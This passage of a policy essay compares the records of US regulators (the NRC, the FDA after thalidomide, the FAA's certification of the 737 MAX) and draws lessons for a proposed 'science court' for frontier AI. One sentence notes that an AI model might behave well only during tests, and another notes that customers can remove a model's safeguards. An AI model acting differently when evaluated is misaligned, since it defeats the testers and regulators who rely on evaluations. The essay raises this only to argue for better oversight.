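Reactor orders fell from 28 to four in the NRC's first year, too soon for the new agency to have caused most of the drop. The table therefore supports the critics less than it first appears to. US electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards. Interest rates also rose, which made plants that take ten years to build more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, and they also cancelled coal plants.

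Costs also began to rise before the split. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, whose 2016 study in Energy Policy is the source of the cost figures, found that costs roughly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident at Three Mile Island. Regulation could still be partly responsible, because the Atomic Energy Commission was tightening its rules by then. After the accident, the NRC ordered changes to reactors that were half built, so builders had to redo finished work.

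In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers made up more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules accounted for only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. The regulator's share is still uncertain, because some of the extra supervisors were there to satisfy the NRC.

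Recent projects suggest that getting a licence is not the main obstacle to building reactors. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. New reactors in Finland and France were more than ten years late under different regulators. South Korea built reactors more cheaply by using experienced companies and repeating the same designs.

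The blame argument fits one part of the record. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. More reactors would have prevented more deaths, but Congress never summoned the NRC to explain the deaths from coal smoke.

The NRC was much less strict with a plant that was already running. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in its steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

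Politicians have since tried to speed up the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a statement that still puts public safety first but adds the aim of "enabling" nuclear technology through "efficient and reliable licensing". In May President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was fired without cause.

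The first results concern speed. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking about 18 months instead of the planned 27. The commissioners approved construction in March 2026. TerraPower hopes to finish the reactor around 2030, so nobody knows yet whether faster reviews will produce cheaper reactors or more accidents. A new mission statement does not change who takes the blame for an accident, but officials who have seen a commissioner dismissed may now also fear the consequences of delay.

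### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked its sale in the United States because she thought the tests were inadequate. But American companies could still give doctors unapproved drugs for experimental use, with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets, and about 20,000 patients took the drug. At least 624 of them were pregnant, and ten women who took it early in pregnancy had deformed babies.

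At the time, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. In 1962 Congress removed the time limit, put human testing under the FDA's supervision and required proof that a drug worked. Supervised testing was a direct response to the American thalidomide cases. The proof requirement did not respond directly to them, because thalidomide's problem was its danger, and Kelsey had already stopped it under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted companies to prove their drugs worked so that they could not charge high prices for useless ones.

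Drug applications became much longer. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for another in 1968.

### The drugs that never arrived

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients had lost. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman used data for 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year.

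The missing drugs would have done little good if most of them were useless. Peltzman reasoned that demand for a useless drug should fall within a few years as doctors learn from experience. He found that demand for new drugs hardly fell, either before or after the law, and concluded that little money had been wasted on useless ones. By Seidman's account, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year in wasted spending, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. On these estimates, the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

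FDA officials answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. They pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before the law. The number had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, but Peltzman's model accounted for that fall. The officials also said that the number of important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective.

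Peltzman's own evidence has a weak point that the hearings missed. He used the American Medical Association's ratings to check how many new drugs might be useless. By his count, the association's experts considered 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He did not accept that the law had reduced the share of poor drugs, partly because chance alone would produce differences this large almost 7% of the time. That is a poor reason to dismiss a fall from 10% to 2%, which is what the law's supporters had hoped for. His better argument was his calculation that waste had fallen only in line with the total value of new drugs.

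More generally, the model may be wrong to assume that drug research would have continued as before without the new law. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies more careful anyway. Both changes would have affected Britain too, so comparing it with the United States helps isolate the law's effect. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71, a shift that is hard to explain by a lack of easy discoveries alone.

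Senator Gaylord Nelson, one of Peltzman's critics, asked him to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. American patients were better off for the delay in practolol's case, because doctors in Britain later found that it could damage patients' eyes and abdomens. Its maker withdrew it from general use within a few years of the hearings.

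*Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while several appeared in Britain. According to Seidman, staff blamed a single official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs on the market. The FDA's managers eventually accepted that there was a problem, and Wardell told the Senate in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly.

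### When delay has visible victims

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner at the time, gave the best direct evidence that regulators are blamed more for approving drugs than for failing to approve them. He said his staff could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals had been too frequent to count. Schmidt had an interest in making Congress sound unfair, but anyone could have checked his claim against the list of hearings.

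The AIDS epidemic led patients to complain about delay, because they knew exactly which drugs they were waiting for. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in less than four months in 1987. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters, and it soon wrote new rules to speed up drugs for deadly diseases. This fits the blame argument, since the FDA moved faster once delay had visible victims.

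Pressure from patients can also push an agency too far. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease after patient groups campaigned for it. The agency had asked eleven outside advisers whether the evidence showed that the drug worked, and ten voted no while one was uncertain. The maker stopped selling the drug in 2024.

Faster approval can be very valuable when the evidence is good. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent study of the costs of FDA regulation, estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of people, so the FDA saved time without giving up the main safeguard.

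### One standard for every disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, found that the FDA could be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. A typical drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a drug that does nothing will pass. They calculated that this chance should be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer drugs.

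An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method for 25 diseases. It measures the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death) as

severity = (D + Y) / (D + N)

where D is the number of deaths in a year, Y is the number of years of healthy life that patients lose to disability, and N is the number of people living with the disease. The harm from a useless drug's side effects is 0.07 on the same scale. A trial has to balance that harm against the harm of leaving the disease untreated.

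| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In simplified form, approval is the better choice when the probability that a drug works is above

0.07 / (0.07 + severity)

This comes to about 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. Someone with pancreatic cancer has little to lose if a drug fails and could gain a great deal if it works. Most men with prostate cancer live for years, so side effects matter more to them.

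Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all drugs entering a trial work, which is generous for pancreatic cancer. If only one in ten worked, a trial of the same size should pass about 8% of useless drugs instead of 28%. That is still three times the usual standard, so their conclusion about pancreatic cancer still holds. They also assumed that every drug has the same side effects, and left out how companies would respond. If the FDA approved more weak drugs, companies might run weaker trials, and doctors would learn less about the drugs they prescribe.

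The FDA still pays special attention to the risk of approving useless drugs. In January 2026 it published guidance on Bayesian trials, which let researchers combine new results with earlier evidence. But the first approach it proposed was to adjust these trials to the conventional error rate, according to a statistics blog's *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

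Aviation regulators made the opposite mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new American airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do this for it. These employees once answered directly to the FAA, but from 2009 those at Boeing answered to Boeing managers.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. During development, Boeing gave more power to software that could push the plane's nose down by itself. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

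The 737 MAX's flight-control software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and most other countries followed. The FAA was among the last to do so, three days after the crash.

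Yet flying became far safer over the same decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding worldwide fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The FAA delegated work to company employees throughout, so delegation does not always lead to disaster, and the change in whom those employees answered to may have mattered more.

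Regulators were only partly responsible for making flying safer. Engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and instruments began to warn of mountains and other aircraft. Airlines also had a strong interest in safety, because passengers avoid companies whose planes crash. But regulators made many of these improvements compulsory, including for airlines that would have preferred not to pay for them.

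The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying is hard to explain if officials always prefer to refuse, because its officials had been warned and were bound to take much of the blame for a second crash. But the plane, like the Davis-Besse reactor, was already in use. Grounding it would have immediately stranded passengers and cost airlines money, and both groups would have complained. The painkiller Vioxx was also already in use when a trial published in 2000 linked it to heart attacks. The FDA did not add a warning until 2002, and the maker withdrew the drug in 2004.

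Regulators therefore seem to attract less blame for blocking a new drug or reactor, which few people will miss, than for taking away something many people use every day. AI developers can release a model before any outside body has judged it, and millions of people may depend on it within weeks. Governments would then be under pressure to ignore a finding of danger that they might have acted on a month earlier.

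### What these records cannot show

Nobody has seen the same industry at the same time with and without its regulator. Britain is a useful comparison for American drug regulation, but it also tightened its rules after thalidomide, and companies sometimes abandoned drugs altogether when they could not sell them in the United States. These effects would make the American law's impact look smaller than it was, while other differences between the two countries could make it look larger.

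Governments also tend to reform regulators after something has gone wrong, which can make a reform look more effective than it is. Suppose serious accidents happen at random, about once a decade on average, and a legislature acts after a decade with three. The next decade would probably have fewer accidents even if the new law did nothing.

Most of the cases that people remember are failures. Thalidomide and the 737 MAX became famous because they went badly, and Vogtle because it cost so much. Routine aircraft certifications do not lead to hearings, so a list of well-known cases cannot show how often regulators fail, though it can help someone designing a new institution see how failures happened. Nuclear accidents are so rare that even a complete list would not show whether the NRC made reactors safer than the Atomic Energy Commission had.

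The comparison with a science court is also limited because these agencies decide what companies may sell. Judges who only find facts might get less blame for either kind of mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a closer match for a science court. It investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or ground a plane. In the mid-1970s Congress separated it from the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department's own agencies. The transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days, and agencies and companies have adopted about four in five of them. A fact-finder can therefore have a lot of influence without a veto. But the board usually starts with wreckage and flight recorders, and a science court would often lack such evidence because it would be judging accidents that have not happened yet.

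Even good records do not help if nobody has to act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board found that government data had already listed more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners there since late 2021.

### Which parts of drug approval would suit AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell ask what makes drug approval work and whether AI has the same features. They take no position on whether the FDA's rules are the best ones for drugs. Carpenter's theory of regulators' reputations also predicts when regulators will decline new powers.

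Approval regulation combines required testing with the power to refuse approval, and each strengthens the other. Drug companies run more tests, and run them the way the regulator wants, because they cannot sell a drug without the results. They also behave well because they will need approval for another drug in a few years. Frontier AI developers release new models often, so the same incentive could work on them.

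Some other conditions are partly in place. The FDA can supervise drug companies because it knows who they are, and the leading AI developers are also few and well known. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice it. This could change if training became cheaper or if many small companies learned to modify powerful models.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell say it is unclear when a modified model should count as a new one. Thieves could also copy an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf. A regulator might therefore need to approve some stages of development as well as the release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, which makes this argument stronger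 than it was in 2024.

The greatest difficulty may be measurement. Drug regulators know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen from trials with thousands of patients. Nobody has a similar list of harms for frontier AI. Testers can look for dangers they have imagined, but they may miss others. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well only during tests.

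Testing after release would not easily fill the gap, because a company has much less reason to test quickly once it can sell its product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell still think approval regulation could suit AI eventually. American drug law developed over decades. The 1906 law let officials remove bad drugs only after they were on sale. Drugs needed approval before sale from 1938 and proof of effectiveness from 1962. Governments could similarly start with lighter rules for AI and learn from them. Fear of losing business need not lead countries to compete for the weakest rules, since Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and later tightened them. But Carpenter and Ezell accept that learning from experience is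 a poor plan if people cannot recover from the first disaster.

A science court could help with the measurement problem even if no government adopted licensing. Judges could compare tests and say which ones reliably reveal a danger. Obtaining evidence would be harder. Drug companies give the FDA thousands of pages so that they can sell their drugs, but a court with no influence over sales could offer AI companies no similar incentive. A government could solve this by requiring companies to cooperate with the court in order to sell a frontier model, while still making the decision about the model itself.

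### Lessons for a science court

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because one agency should not both promote an industry and judge its safety. A science court should likewise have no duty to help AI companies grow. But that separation is not enough, because the FAA lost its duty to promote aviation in 1996 and still handed Boeing responsibility for most of the MAX certification plans twenty years later. When the court has to rely on a developer's engineers to run a test, those engineers should report to the court until the test ends, and the developer should have no say in their pay or promotion until then.

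The change to the MAX's software suggests that a developer should have to tell the court if it makes a model more powerful or connects it to new tools after the court has issued a finding on it. Nobody should then be able to cite the old finding as evidence that the new version is safe.

Schmidt's search for hearings into unapproved drugs suggests another safeguard. Each year, the court could hire outside experts to re-examine a random sample of its findings, half of danger and half of safety. Otherwise, most of the errors people discovered would be missed dangers, and the judges would learn to prefer false alarms. The FDA held up heart drugs for years partly because one official could delay approvals. No single member of the court's staff should be able to keep a case from the judges. The court should also compare its findings with those of testing institutes in other countries, as Wardell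 compared American and British drugs.

The different results for pancreatic and prostate cancer are a reason to use different standards for different AI risks. When governments apply their own limits to the court's probabilities, they could set a lower limit for the risk that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon than for the risk that it helps someone write spam.

Deadlines may also make safety reviews less reliable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews with target dates. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their figures. The NRC's new 18-month limit could have the same effect. Science-court judges who run out of time should therefore be allowed to publish a provisional finding instead of having to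 call a model safe or dangerous.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that there would be 15 more crashes, but it did not publish the estimate. A congressional committee released it a year later, after a second plane had crashed. If a model that the court has judged safe is involved in a serious incident, the court should have to publish its new estimate of the danger within days. Governments might still leave the model in service, but its users would know what the experts expected.
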